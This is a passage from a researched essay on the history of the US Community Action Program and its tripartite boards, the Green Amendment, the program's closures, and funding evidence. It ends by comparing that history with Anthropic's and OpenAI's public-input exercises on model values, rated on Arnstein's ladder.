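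### The Green Amendment

The riots of 1967 gave opponents of community action their best chance to attack it. LaRochelle cites polls taken after that summer in which 71 percent of white Americans believed that someone had organized the riots. At House hearings in August, Green objected to paying people outside government to overturn the decisions of elected officials. Newark's councilmen had made much the same objection two years earlier.

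Her amendment became law on December 23, when Johnson signed an act that rewrote all the rules for community action. Until then, OEO could choose a private group over the mayor's objection. Under the act, a state, city or county could become the community action agency for its area or designate a nonprofit instead. OEO could bypass these governments only if the local agency had failed to produce or carry out a satisfactory plan, or if no government was willing to take part.

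Congress also specified the makeup of the tripartite board, which could have up to 51 members. Public officials, including the chief elected official or a representative, filled a third of the seats if enough of them would serve. Democratically chosen representatives of the poor filled at least a third. The remaining seats went to business, labor, churches, schools, charities and other major groups.

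Representatives of the poor and of private groups could serve no more than three years in a row and six in all, but public officials, such as a mayor's deputy, had no limit. A resident might therefore have to leave soon after learning to read the budget.

Some of the new rules helped the poor. An executive committee now had to reflect the makeup of the full board, so a board could no longer leave the poor off the committee that made many of its decisions. Agencies had to open their books to the public and hold hearings when community groups asked for them. Congress barred staff from joining illegal protests as part of their work, but it did not bar them from legal ones.

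The most important change limited the board's power when a city ran the agency itself. A nonprofit agency's board could appoint senior staff, set major policies and approve plans. A city-run agency's board had the same mix of members, but Congress promised it only a "full opportunity to participate" in developing and carrying out programs. A mayor who took over an agency could therefore keep every resident on the board and still make the decisions. On Arnstein's ladder, residents who had been sharing power would drop to something like placation.

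Critics called this the "bosses and boll weevil" amendment, after the big-city politicians and conservative southern Democrats it pleased. The Harvard Crimson's *Setback for the Poverty War* (1967) described it as an attempt to break up the coalition of southern Democrats and Republicans, and warned that city halls would use the program for patronage. The Johnson administration publicly criticized the amendment, but LaRochelle found that its liaison staff privately supported it because they expected Congress to dismantle the program otherwise.

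### The amendment's effects

Congress required a study of the new rules by April 1969. The Office of Economic Opportunity (1968) hired the research firm Daniel Yankelovich, Inc., and informed the mayor of Atlanta, among others, by letter that his city was in the sample. Existing agencies could operate under the old provisions until June 30, 1968, according to a transition rule reprinted in the U.S. Code (2021). The study could therefore cover only the amendment's first effects, since its report was due at most nine months after that date. During the transition, each new grant to an existing agency also had to provide for transferring the agency's money, records and authority if the government designated a different agency.

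The amendment seems to have done less damage than its opponents feared. LaRochelle notes that recent research has found no dramatic curtailment of community action, although the amendment did take some administrative power from OEO. The seat rules set a third as the minimum for the poor, so they could still hold a majority, like the one San Francisco's residents had won, as long as officials got their third.

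### Why an unused power can still matter

Community action may have survived the amendment because most mayors were satisfied with their agencies. In many cities, local officials already appointed most board members, so there was little to take over. A city that took over an agency would also have to answer for the program's failures and explain to poor residents why it had pushed their agency aside.

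But the option could affect an agency even if the mayor never used it. Suppose a director is choosing between a job training class and a campaign by public housing tenants against the city. Before 1967, a mayor who disliked the campaign had to persuade OEO to cut off the money, as Syracuse's mayor did. Afterward, he could try to get the city to designate another agency, so the director could see that the class was safer without anyone making a threat.

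If enough directors reasoned this way, mayors would have had little reason to complain or intervene, and the result would look much the same as if they had never minded the organizing. To tell which happened, we would need to know how agencies spent their money and whether those that had organized tenants or voters before 1967 stopped.

### Nixon fails to close OEO, and Reagan succeeds

The agencies still depended on OEO, which Richard Nixon had campaigned in 1968 on closing. As president, he first moved other programs out of OEO, including Head Start, which went to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, but community action stayed. In January 1973, he sent Congress a budget with no new money for community action. Local governments that liked their agencies could pay for them out of general federal aid.

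To carry this out, Nixon made Howard Phillips acting director of OEO. Phillips was a conservative activist who called the idea of treating the poor as a class apart "a Marxist notion." He immediately told the agencies to start winding down. Four of them sued, as did OEO's employee unions.

In April William Jones, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the shutdown was "unauthorized by law, illegal and in excess of statutory authority." A president's budget is only a proposal, and Congress had not acted on this one, so Phillips had no authority to close a program that Congress had created. He had also failed to submit the reorganization plan that the law required for abolishing an agency, or to give employees 30 days' notice. Four senators sued separately, arguing that Nixon had never properly nominated Phillips and that the Senate had never confirmed him. Jones agreed that Phillips held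 the job illegally, and Phillips resigned soon after.

Congress replaced OEO the next year with the Community Services Administration. The House bill would have put community action inside the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, according to the conference report on U.S. Congress' *Headstart, Economic Opportunity, and Community Partnership Act of 1974* (1974). The new agency instead remained independent. In fiscal year 1980 it received more than $2 billion, nearly three-quarters of it for emergency help with energy costs.

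In the summer of 1981, Ronald Reagan's first year as president, Congress passed his budget plan, which repealed the Economic Opportunity Act, abolished the federal agency that oversaw community action and created the Community Services Block Grant. A block grant is a sum that the federal government gives each state to spend on a broad purpose.

Reagan had put Dwight Ink, an experienced administrator, in charge of the agency in June. Ink planned the closure but waited for the law to pass before carrying it out. He consulted Democrats, including Senator Edward Kennedy, met the headquarters staff in person, and set up a service to help employees find other jobs. Unions sued over the layoffs and lost. The agency closed on September 30, 48 days after the law passed.

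LaRochelle attributes much of the difference to Ink's skill and what Reagan's officials had learned from 1973. Ink's management probably prevented much trouble, though some of the evidence comes from a report he and his colleagues wrote about their own work. The act of Congress seems more important. Jones had stopped Phillips because Congress had not agreed to the closure, and a more tactful director would have had the same problem.

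The local agencies also had less to lose in 1981 than in 1973. Nixon had wanted to end their federal grants, but Congress under Reagan reserved 90 percent of the block grant for organizations that kept the tripartite board and other main features of community action. Most of the immediate losses therefore fell on the federal staff in Washington and the regional offices. Their unions were in a weaker position than in 1973, and in the summer of 1981 Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers.

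The 1973 case is this history's best example of a participatory program surviving a hostile sponsor. The agencies won because they could ask a court to enforce a statute. CDGM had no comparable right when its grant expired. A public board created by an AI developer's company policy wouldn't have one either, unless the board could enforce a contract or charter against the developer.

### The block grant in 2026

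Since 1981 most of the money has gone through the states, which must pass on at least 90 percent of what they receive. According to the National Association of Counties' *Support Community Services Block Grant (CSBG)*, nearly 1,000 community action agencies now cover 99 percent of the country's counties. Most are private nonprofits, but 159 grantees are units of local government.

The board rule has changed little since 1967. Under the U.S. Code's *Tripartite boards*, elected officials or their representatives fill a third of a private agency's board, with appointed officials filling in if too few elected ones are available. At least a third of the members must be chosen democratically to represent low-income residents. The rest come from business, labor, religious, educational and other groups. When Congress rewrote the law in 1998, its list of these groups included law enforcement, which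 was not on the 1967 list. A public agency can use a different method of involving low-income people if the state specifies one.

The block grant's funding is less secure than the rule. The Congressional Research Service (2018) notes that the grant's authorization expired in 2003 and that Congress has funded it one year at a time since then. When the first Trump administration proposed eliminating the grant for 2018, the appropriations committees of both houses refused, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Community Services Block Grants (CSBG)*.

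In its budget for fiscal year 2027, the White House (2026) proposed eliminating the grant for the sixth time, calling it "a duplicative slush fund for woke Community Action Agencies." Its more serious arguments were that government audits had noted the program could not show that it reduces poverty, and that other federal programs already pay for food aid and job training. The lack of evidence is a weakness, though it is hard to measure the results of a grant that each community may spend differently. That flexibility has been useful in emergencies. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that Congress has sent extra money through the block grant after hurricanes, wildfires and the economic damage of COVID-19.

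Congress has so far kept funding the block grant, which received $770 million in 2024, or $804 million with its related programs. A funding table from the National Council on Aging lists the block grant at $775 million for 2026. If the states pass on 90 percent of that, the average agency gets about $700,000. Agencies have other sources of money, but this is the grant that requires the tripartite board. The same table lists the Community Development Block Grant, the successor to Model Cities, at $3.3 billion, more than four times as much. Much of that pays for buildings and public works, so comparing the two amounts doesn't directly measure how Congress values participation.

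The table shows that the president requested nothing for 2027, while the House bill, which the House Appropriations Committee (2026) reported in June, includes $778 million. *Appropriations Chair Collins Releases FY27 HUD Spending Bill Ahead of Thanksgiving Recess* (Kim Johnson, 2026) reported on November 23 that Congress had until December 11 to pass another stopgap funding law or face a government shutdown.

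## How typical the conflicts were: evidence from 98 agencies and from tribal programs

Harlem, Syracuse, Newark and Mississippi are well documented partly because things went wrong there. More than a thousand other agencies ran community action programs. If most of them got along with their local officials, the famous cases show what can happen when a government funds participation but are little evidence of how often it happens.

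### Moynihan's argument

Daniel Patrick Moynihan's *Maximum Feasible Misunderstanding* (1969), the best-known critique of the program, treats the fights as the program's natural result. Moynihan argued that officials had written an untested theory into national law, along with a phrase none of them had defined. Cloward and Ohlin's theory was that the way to prevent delinquency was to reorganize the slums. It was an interesting hypothesis, but nobody had shown that acting on it worked even in one neighborhood. Moynihan thought social scientists were more useful for measuring the results of policies than for supplying theories to policymakers.

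He also described how an agency typically failed. It began with publicity and large promises, then clashed with local government. City hall fought back while the agency was struggling with its own factions and accounts, and the conflict ended in defeat or stalemate. The Syracuse training center went through most of these stages in about a year.

The argument's claim about drafting has held up well. *How Johnson Fought the War on Poverty* (Bailey and Duquette 2014) cites the economist Sar Levitan's judgment that most of the administration officials who testified for the bill were naive about what the participation clause implied. Robert Kennedy was the only one of them who mentioned the clause.

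Conclusions about results depend on which agencies one looks at, and early scholars looked mostly at big cities. Torstensson (2013), in *Beyond the City*, points out that Kenneth Clark and Jeannette Hopkins studied twelve agencies in detail for their 1969 book, none of them rural, and that Greenstone and Peterson covered only the five largest cities. Yet only about 39 percent of the country's poor lived in metropolitan areas and major cities. Newspaper coverage had a similar slant, and by March 1965, seven months after Johnson signed the Act, the Washington Post was running front-page stories about conflict over who would control the local programs.

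In rural areas, the usual complaint was that too little was happening. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 1965 that poor farm areas trailed the cities in winning grants because they had been slow to form groups that could apply. By 1967, community action covered 223 of the 300 poorest rural counties. A presidential commission that year was fairly positive about rural agencies but wanted them to be more efficient and each to cover several counties.

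Michigan's Upper Peninsula was probably more typical than Newark. Torstensson cites stories from one of its newspapers, the Ironwood Daily Globe, with headlines about a small-business advisory meeting, a crafts exhibit and the thousands of people whom local agencies had helped. A small-town paper may cover local institutions favorably, so these stories are weak evidence that the agencies did much good, but the paper would very likely have reported a march on city hall.

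### Ninety-eight agencies

Ryan LaRochelle has made the best attempt to study the program beyond its famous conflicts. In *Reassessing the History of the Community Action Program, 1963–1967* (2018), he assembled a dataset of 98 agencies to see how communities had used the planners' three designs: coordination, collaboration and mobilization. He concluded that most agencies operated "relatively harmoniously" with local governments and welfare groups.

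The 98 agencies are less than a tenth of those that existed, and they are unlikely to be a random sample, because historians can only study agencies that left enough records. Agencies that got into conflicts attracted reporters, federal inspectors and graduate students, so they are probably easier to find in the archives. If so, the program as a whole was even more peaceful than the sample. But a small agency that quietly helped tenants organize might have left no record of it, and would look tamer than it was. The first bias seems larger, though it is hard to be sure.

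Counting agencies may also understate how many people the conflicts affected. One agency served all of Newark, while another might serve a few thousand people in a farm county. If the agencies that fought with officials were mostly in large cities, they served a larger share of the poor than their share of all agencies.

Local governments' behavior in 1968 supports LaRochelle's general picture. The Green Amendment had just given them the power to choose who would run community action in their areas. According to Bailey and Duquette, who again draw on Levitan, 792 of the 1,018 governments affected used this power within the year, and 97 percent of those kept the existing agency, so only about two dozen replaced it.

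Bailey and Duquette call this evidence of widespread local approval, but the approval came from officials. Mayor Daley got along with Chicago's agency because he ran it, and Philadelphia's became harmonious once the mayor's allies controlled the money and the jobs. A count of peaceful agencies therefore includes some where the poor had very little say. The count is evidence against Moynihan's claim that community action usually led to a fight, but not against Arnstein's claim that most agencies gave residents no real power. Arnstein and LaRochelle could easily both be right.

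LaRochelle also reads the law's vagueness differently from Moynihan. He sees the program as a bold administrative experiment, in which communities could try different designs because Congress had not imposed one. That is a fair description of what happened, but the experiment was poorly set up. To learn which designs worked, OEO would have needed comparable records from the agencies, and in 1965 it couldn't even get reliable figures on who sat on their boards.

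### Where the money went

Another way to judge the program is to ask whether the money went to poor places or to politically useful ones. OEO had a lot of freedom here. Congress required it to divide nearly four-fifths of community action money among the states by a formula:

state's share = (share of the nation's unemployed + share of its public assistance recipients + share of its children in families with incomes under $1,000) ÷ 3.

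Michigan had 4.04, 3.89 and 2.72 percent of these groups in 1964, so it was due 3.55 percent of the money, the average of the three. Within a state, OEO could fund any county it chose.

Bailey and Duquette used this freedom as a test of what the Johnson administration wanted. From National Archives records of individual grants, they added up what each of 3,091 counties received from 1965 to 1968, and divided by its 1960 population. They then removed the differences between states, which the formula partly determined, and ran a regression on what remained:

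county's funding = effect of poverty and race + effect of politics + effect of other traits + unexplained remainder.

The poverty and race variables were the share of people in low-income households and the share who were nonwhite. The political variables included how the county voted for president in 1964, how far it had swung toward the Democrats since 1960, and whether its representative held a powerful post in the House. The other variables included age, local taxes, riots, and Vietnam casualties. The authors dropped each group of variables from the regression and measured how much explanatory power was lost.

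| Counties | Variation explained by poverty and race | By politics | By the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | About 3 percent | About 1 percent | 9 percent |
| Outside the South | 25 to 28 percent | About 2 percent | About 42 percent |
| South | Under 1 percent | Under 1 percent | About 3 percent |

Outside the South, then, OEO distributed its money largely in line with its rhetoric, but race seems to have mattered more than income. In an earlier draft, Bailey and Duquette (2013) attributed more than 25 percent of the variation in funding outside the South to the nonwhite share alone. Nationally, a county whose nonwhite share was 16 percentage points higher received about $14 more per resident over the four years, while a county with a similar difference in the share of people in households with incomes under $3,000 received about $8 more.

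Counties that had swung toward the Democrats also got more money, and a typical difference in the size of the swing mattered about as much as a typical difference in income. Nationally, the authors found no sign that powerful House members brought more money to their districts. In their separate results for counties outside the South, those whose Democratic representative chaired a major committee got roughly $20 more per resident, although the estimate is imprecise.

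The southern figures are harder to interpret. Large groups of very poor counties in Mississippi, Georgia and the Carolinas got nothing, and southern states received less than northeastern ones after allowing for their shares of the nation's poor. OEO may have wanted to fund these counties but found no organization able or willing to apply. Mississippi received only about 3 percent of its formula share in the program's first fiscal year, when CDGM had to route its grant through a college to avoid the governor's veto. A regression on county traits would not account for such obstacles.

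### Why the program made enemies

If most agencies were peaceful and the money went to poor places, why did Congress turn on the program so quickly? Bailey and Duquette suggest that OEO's indifference to politics was part of the reason. Political variables explain about 25 percent of the variation in New Deal spending across counties in the 1930s, but about 1 percent for community action. New Deal programs went through state and local politicians, who could take credit for them and had reason to defend them. OEO often bypassed those politicians or funded groups that challenged them, so it gained fewer defenders per dollar.

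They also looked at House elections from 1950 to 1972. In the late 1960s, turnout rose in counties with larger nonwhite populations, especially in the South, but the Democratic vote share fell. A county whose nonwhite share was 16 points higher gave Democrats about 1.4 points less of the vote in 1968. Poorer counties temporarily moved toward the Democrats, with a shift of 1.8 points in 1966 for a similar difference in poverty. The researchers interpret the overall pattern as consistent with a backlash.

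The funding comparison is good evidence that the two programs worked differently. The election results are much weaker evidence that community action caused the backlash, because the regressions relate votes to a county's poverty and racial makeup, not to the grants it received. Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965, and many white southerners would have left the Democratic Party over those laws even if OEO had never existed.

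The backlash is compatible with LaRochelle's finding that most agencies were peaceful. A mayor could be content with his own agency while voters in the same city read about Newark and turned against the whole program. Members of Congress answered to those voters too. The agencies that made headlines may therefore have influenced the law more than the many that didn't. Any participatory scheme that depends on one national sponsor runs the same risk.

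### Tribal councils as agencies

On Indian reservations, OEO usually gave the money to an existing government. *Philosophy of an Indian War* (Cobb 1998), a history of the program on reservations, explains that tribal councils formed the community action agencies and dealt directly with a special Indian desk at OEO. James Wilson, a Sioux from Pine Ridge, ran the desk from 1966, and Native Americans held 85 percent of its positions.

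The Bureau of Indian Affairs, part of the Interior Department, had long designed and run most programs for tribes. In the 1950s Congress had also adopted termination, a policy of ending tribes' special legal relationship with the United States. Many Native Americans therefore read "maximum feasible participation" as a promise that they could run things themselves. Interior Secretary Stewart Udall read it more narrowly, as a way of involving them in decisions while they entered the mainstream of American life. The National Congress of American Indians, which represented many tribes, replied that Native Americans should be free to refuse the mainstream. Moynihan blamed the vague phrase for so much trouble, but it was useful to the tribes because it left room for their reading.

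The councils could hire staff, survey what people needed, and administer programs that several federal departments paid for. Navajos founded the Rough Rock Demonstration School in 1966 with OEO support. The school had an all-Indian board, taught in Navajo, treated English as a second language, and paid elders to tell the tribe's history. Navajo Community College followed in 1968 and became a model for other tribal colleges.

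These agencies had familiar problems too. Some were badly planned or short of money, and others failed because of factions. In some places, the grants strengthened a council that many residents thought didn't represent them. OEO did foresee one difficulty, requiring agencies on reservations with many non-Indian residents to give those residents proportional representation.

### Whether authority lasted longer with a government behind it

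Udall tried several times between 1965 and 1967 to bring OEO's tribal programs under the Interior Department. In April 1966 he met privately with Bureau officials and members of Congress in Santa Fe, and at first refused to let Native Americans take part. Vine Deloria, who directed the National Congress of American Indians, called an emergency meeting. Representatives of 62 tribes came to Santa Fe, got into the government's meeting, and made Udall promise to consult them on future legislation. Deloria believed Interior would otherwise have taken over the programs. He wrote afterward that "for the first time tribes can plan and run their own programs."

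CDGM's supporters in Mississippi also organized an impressive protest that year, but won back only part of what they had lost. One difference is that CDGM existed to run a grant, so OEO could replace it by funding another organization. Replacing the Navajo government would have been much harder. A tribal council also had other business, so it would continue, with its own members and leaders, after a grant ended.

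Later events fit this explanation. In March 1968 Johnson called for an Indian policy based on self-help and self-determination, and Cobb traces that policy to community action. The Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act of 1975 then gave tribes the right to take over federal programs under contract, but nonprofit agencies in the cities won no comparable right.

But this is thin evidence for a general rule. Cobb's history stops in 1968, and he presents community action as a forerunner of self-determination without showing that it produced the 1975 law. Tribal leaders had asked for local control at a conference in Chicago in 1961, before OEO existed. Tribes also had treaties, unlike neighborhoods in Newark. Even so, Congress could end federal recognition of a tribe, as it had with the Menominee and Klamath only a few years earlier, with disastrous results.

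Model Cities gave its money to city hall, and its successor is much better funded than community action's, so money may well last longer when it goes to governments. But the authority that lasted in cities belonged mainly to mayors and councils, and most of their voters were not poor. A tribal council governed many of the people the program was meant to serve, so the authority it gained was closer to being theirs. That depended on whether the council represented them, which people on some reservations doubted.

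### What lasted: services and participation

OEO recorded more than 18 million participants in community action programs, equal to about half the country's poor. Most of them must have used a service rather than helped run one, since the boards and committees had far fewer seats. People judging what the program achieved can easily confuse these two kinds of participation. A child could benefit from learning to read at a preschool even if her mother had no say in choosing the teacher.

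The services have a fairly good record. The official poverty rate fell from 19 percent in 1964 to about 11 percent in 1973, though a growing economy and larger programs such as Social Security caused much of the decline. Studies of particular programs are better evidence, and Bailey and Duquette cite a growing number that find long-term gains in health and skills, and less racial inequality, from many of the antipoverty programs of the time.

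Head Start is the clearest survivor of community action, and it received about 38 percent of community action money in the 1960s. According to *Pricing the priceless child 2.0*, a study of how Americans invest in young children, federal funding per child rose from $6,550 in 1985 to more than $14,000 in 2020, after adjusting for inflation. Those figures show that Congress values preschool, but they don't measure how much say parents have in it. In Mississippi, parents lost influence as early as 1966 even though funding continued, because OEO moved Head Start money from CDGM's committees to a board of prominent citizens.

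The gains from participation are smaller and harder to measure. The best evidence is still Eisinger's survey of Black officials, some of whom had served in a community action agency before they won office. Cobb describes a similar path on the Salt River reservation in Arizona, where women who had worked as aides in Head Start and other programs later entered tribal politics. Some people in both groups would probably have become leaders anyway.

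Rough Rock is a stronger case for participation, because participation there changed the service itself. The Bureau of Indian Affairs could have built and staffed another good school, but nothing in its record suggests that the school would have taught in Navajo. Navajos called a Bureau school by a name meaning "school of the federal government" and Rough Rock by one meaning "the Navajo's school." A seat on the board may make little difference to patients at a health clinic, where residents and officials often want much the same thing. It matters more when they disagree about what the service is for.

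## What AI developers have done with public input on model values

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public what a model's values should be. Anthropic had participants write and vote on principles, and OpenAI had its participants rank a model's answers. Neither company has given the public the kind of say over those values that Rough Rock's board had over whether its school would teach in Navajo.

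### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic's model Claude followed a constitution compiled by the company's employees. Anthropic acknowledged in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing the model's values. It worked with an outside group, the Collective Intelligence Project, to ask about 1,000 Americans to draft a different constitution, and then trained a model on it.

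*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography, though it could not match them by race. The organizers invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in trial runs without this screen had been confused and gone off topic. They thought the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. But having discussed AI in the past month is a stricter test than having heard of ChatGPT, so the sample probably left out many people whom AI would still affect.

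Participants used Polis, an online platform where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements. The organizers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. After 30 votes, participants could add statements for others to vote on. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, so most of the statements came from them rather than the organizers.

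After the Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements, 275 remained. It removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful remarks, as most organizers would, but also statements about what the product could do or who should be allowed to use it. One removed statement was that the AI should report illegal activity, which a chatbot in 2023 couldn't do. An AI agent with access to email could do it today, so whether it should is now a question about values.

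Polis divided the voters into two groups with similar opinions. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' estimated rates of agreement:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

In the raw data, group A had 708 members and group B had 386. Suppose 90 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B agreed with a statement. About 76 percent of all participants would support it, but its score would be 0.45, and the researchers dropped everything below about 0.72. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 percent agreement in each to be kept. The larger group therefore couldn't just outvote the smaller one. The cutoff was somewhat arbitrary, since the researchers set it to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

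Most statements were not very controversial. For the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were 75 percentage points apart. But the scoring rule also removed the disagreements that did exist. It excluded both a statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The constitution gave no guidance on how to weigh one principle against another, so that was left to the model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models to judges, who turn to considerations such as justice and policy when the existing rules support more than one answer.

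Staff combined similar statements and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that." Anthropic then trained two small models in the same way, one on the public constitution and one on the company's own. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 percent) and grade-school math (85.6 and 85.2 percent). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

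These results are good evidence that public input needn't make a model less capable. They are weaker evidence that the model did what participants wanted, because nobody directly measured how well it followed its constitution. Staff also made training choices that the participants never saw. For example, early versions of both models answered "hey" by apologizing for previous harmful responses, and staff fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness.

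The public model seems to have remained an experiment. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added to Claude's constitution one principle from the research, which encourages respect for disability rights. Anthropic does not seem to have credited the vote with any other change to a commercial model.

### OpenAI's ranking exercise

When OpenAI announced an earlier version of its Model Spec, it wrote that it wanted to consider "much more broad public input" in the future. It described its first full attempt at this in *Collective alignment* (August 2025). About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their own languages.

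OpenAI selected prompts for which people might reasonably want different answers, and showed each participant 5 to 20 of them, each with four possible answers. Participants ranked the answers and explained their rankings, but did not write principles or comment on the Spec.

OpenAI then gave the Spec to one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers according to it. The participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

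The 80 percent agreement is hard to interpret. The model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it might have matched the participants partly because of that training rather than because the Spec reflected their views. OpenAI acknowledged this, and that another model might interpret the Spec differently.

Where the rankings differed, OpenAI tried two methods of finding changes to the Spec that would bring it closer to the participants' views. In one, a model proposed amendments and tested whether they increased agreement. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and drafted amendments, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

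Staff then reviewed the proposals internally. They adopted some, deferred some and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility." They were less willing to change the Spec's higher-priority rules. The two areas that stood out among the proposals they did not adopt appear to have been targeted political content and erotica. OpenAI worried that permissive rules on political content could allow mass manipulation, a danger that someone judging a single message would not see. On erotica, it noted that participants had not weighed children's safety or the risk that users would become emotionally reliant on the model.

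Both concerns are reasonable, but OpenAI had chosen to show participants one conversation at a time, and it could have explained these risks and asked them again. It also didn't ask participants whether the final amendments matched what they had meant. Unlike OpenAI's participants, residents of San Francisco's Western Addition could say at a public meeting that their board had misjudged what they wanted, and in January 1966 they changed its decision.

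### CoVal

Participants in the 2025 study also rated six prepared criteria for a good answer to each prompt, and could write their own. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released these criteria as a public dataset in January 2026. They used language models to remove unclear or irrelevant entries, which left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

The dataset has two versions. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and it includes neither of these. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

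The full version can also be used to score a model's answers. Each criterion that an answer meets contributes

average rating × fourth root of the number of people who rated it.

Participants didn't see each other's written criteria, so each criterion they wrote had only one rater. A prepared criterion with 16 raters therefore counted twice as much as a participant's own criterion with the same rating. This makes statistical sense, since 16 opinions are better evidence than one, but it also favored OpenAI's wording over the participants'.

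In a follow-up study with 982 people, participants preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60 percent of the time. The criteria therefore partly reflected what people wanted but predicted individual choices poorly. OpenAI released CoVal for others to study and labeled the criteria as participants' views, not its own. It did not promise to train its models on them.

### The documents in force in late 2026

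On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values for its models: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm to a minimum, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change mainly to the models' growing abilities, which require them to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The company does not seem to have put the values to a public vote or panel first.

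According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. This arrangement gives no role to people who are neither developers nor users. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one and found that the Spec was still the only source of top-priority instructions. Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI had played down passages telling the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI doesn't have to answer published objections like this one.

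Public feedback may still have influenced the document. OpenAI said in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that many earlier changes had come from public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and efforts to gather "democratic inputs." Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it reflects the company's current thinking and will change over time. It doesn't appear to have come from a public vote, and the 2023 method may suit it less well. Participants then helped write a list of principles, and adding a sentence to a list is fairly easy. Mowshowitz describes the current document as emphasizing character and virtue, and a coherent description of a character would be harder to assemble from sentences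 that people approved one at a time.

### How much power the public received

Arnstein's ladder ranks participation by how much power citizens have over the result.

| Exercise or document | Who chose the questions | Who could refuse the answers | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's vote, 2023 | The organizers at first, then mostly participants | The Collective Intelligence Project as moderator, then Anthropic | Consultation, for the commercial model |
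| OpenAI's rankings, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Consultation |
| CoVal, 2026 | OpenAI, with room for participants' own criteria | OpenAI | Consultation |
| Model Spec, October 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Consultation, through public feedback |
| Claude's constitution, January 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Informing, unless Anthropic also consulted the public |

Anthropic's vote is the hardest to classify. The votes largely determined the text for the experimental model, which comes close to partnership. But the organizers controlled the moderation and the cutoff, and the model was not a commercial product. Anthropic was free to take one principle and leave the rest for the Claude that people used.

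None of these exercises gave members of the public a seat on any board or council. Even Philadelphia's weak neighborhood councils met repeatedly, so their members could learn how the program worked and bargain over jobs. Participants in the AI companies' exercises answered a set of questions, mostly on their own, and had no further role.

### The legibility trap

Some critics think institutions collect public input in a way that protects them from it. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, call this the "legibility trap," drawing on James Scott's account of how states simplify society to administer it. An institution that wants credit for consulting people has to document the consultation, so it decides in advance what to record, such as the number of meetings or comments on listed topics. The objections that would limit it most, such as a demand not to use a system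 at all, don't fit those categories and are left out of the record. Running the meetings better doesn't help, because the institution has already set the categories.

The evidence comes from 22 documents about AI and surveillance technology in three American local governments, not from AI developers. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reported holding six community meetings about a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. The participants named in its evaluation were mostly staff, service providers, advocates and funders, and the documents don't show that any families whose data the tool used took part. In Detroit, residents campaigned for years against police use of facial recognition, but the city council extended the contract in 2020. The council later required a public hearing and a vote on new surveillance technology, with an exception for "exigent circumstances" that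 the police would define.

Oakland, California, did better. Before approving a surveillance technology, its city council must consider a citizen commission's recommendation and find that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena credit four features: a binding power to refuse, a body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the city, and annual reviews. But the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of failing to provide documents the commission had requested.

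The Detroit case fits the theory less well than the Allegheny one. The elected council heard residents' demand to stop using facial recognition and voted against it. That may have been a bad decision, but it is different from never registering the demand. The three cases were also chosen for their differences, so they can't show how common the trap is.

OpenAI's exercise resembles it fairly closely. A participant who thought a chatbot should stay out of politics altogether could rank the most cautious answer first and explain why, but could not propose that rule to the other participants. Anthropic's format was more open. Someone proposed that "AI should not give advice," a fairly radical objection to a chatbot, and participants voted on it, but it got too little support to pass. An open agenda can let in objections that a fixed set of prompts would exclude. But even if the statement had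 passed, it would have applied only to the experimental model.

### Why developers keep the final decision

OpenAI opened its 2025 report by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. It still decides what goes into the Spec, and it reviews the public's preferences before acting on them. It says specialists in safety, law, policy and engineering need to check each change because model behavior is too complicated for anyone to hold all of it in mind. It also says that participants may not see risks that arise only at scale, and that 1,000 people are a small sample of the world's population.

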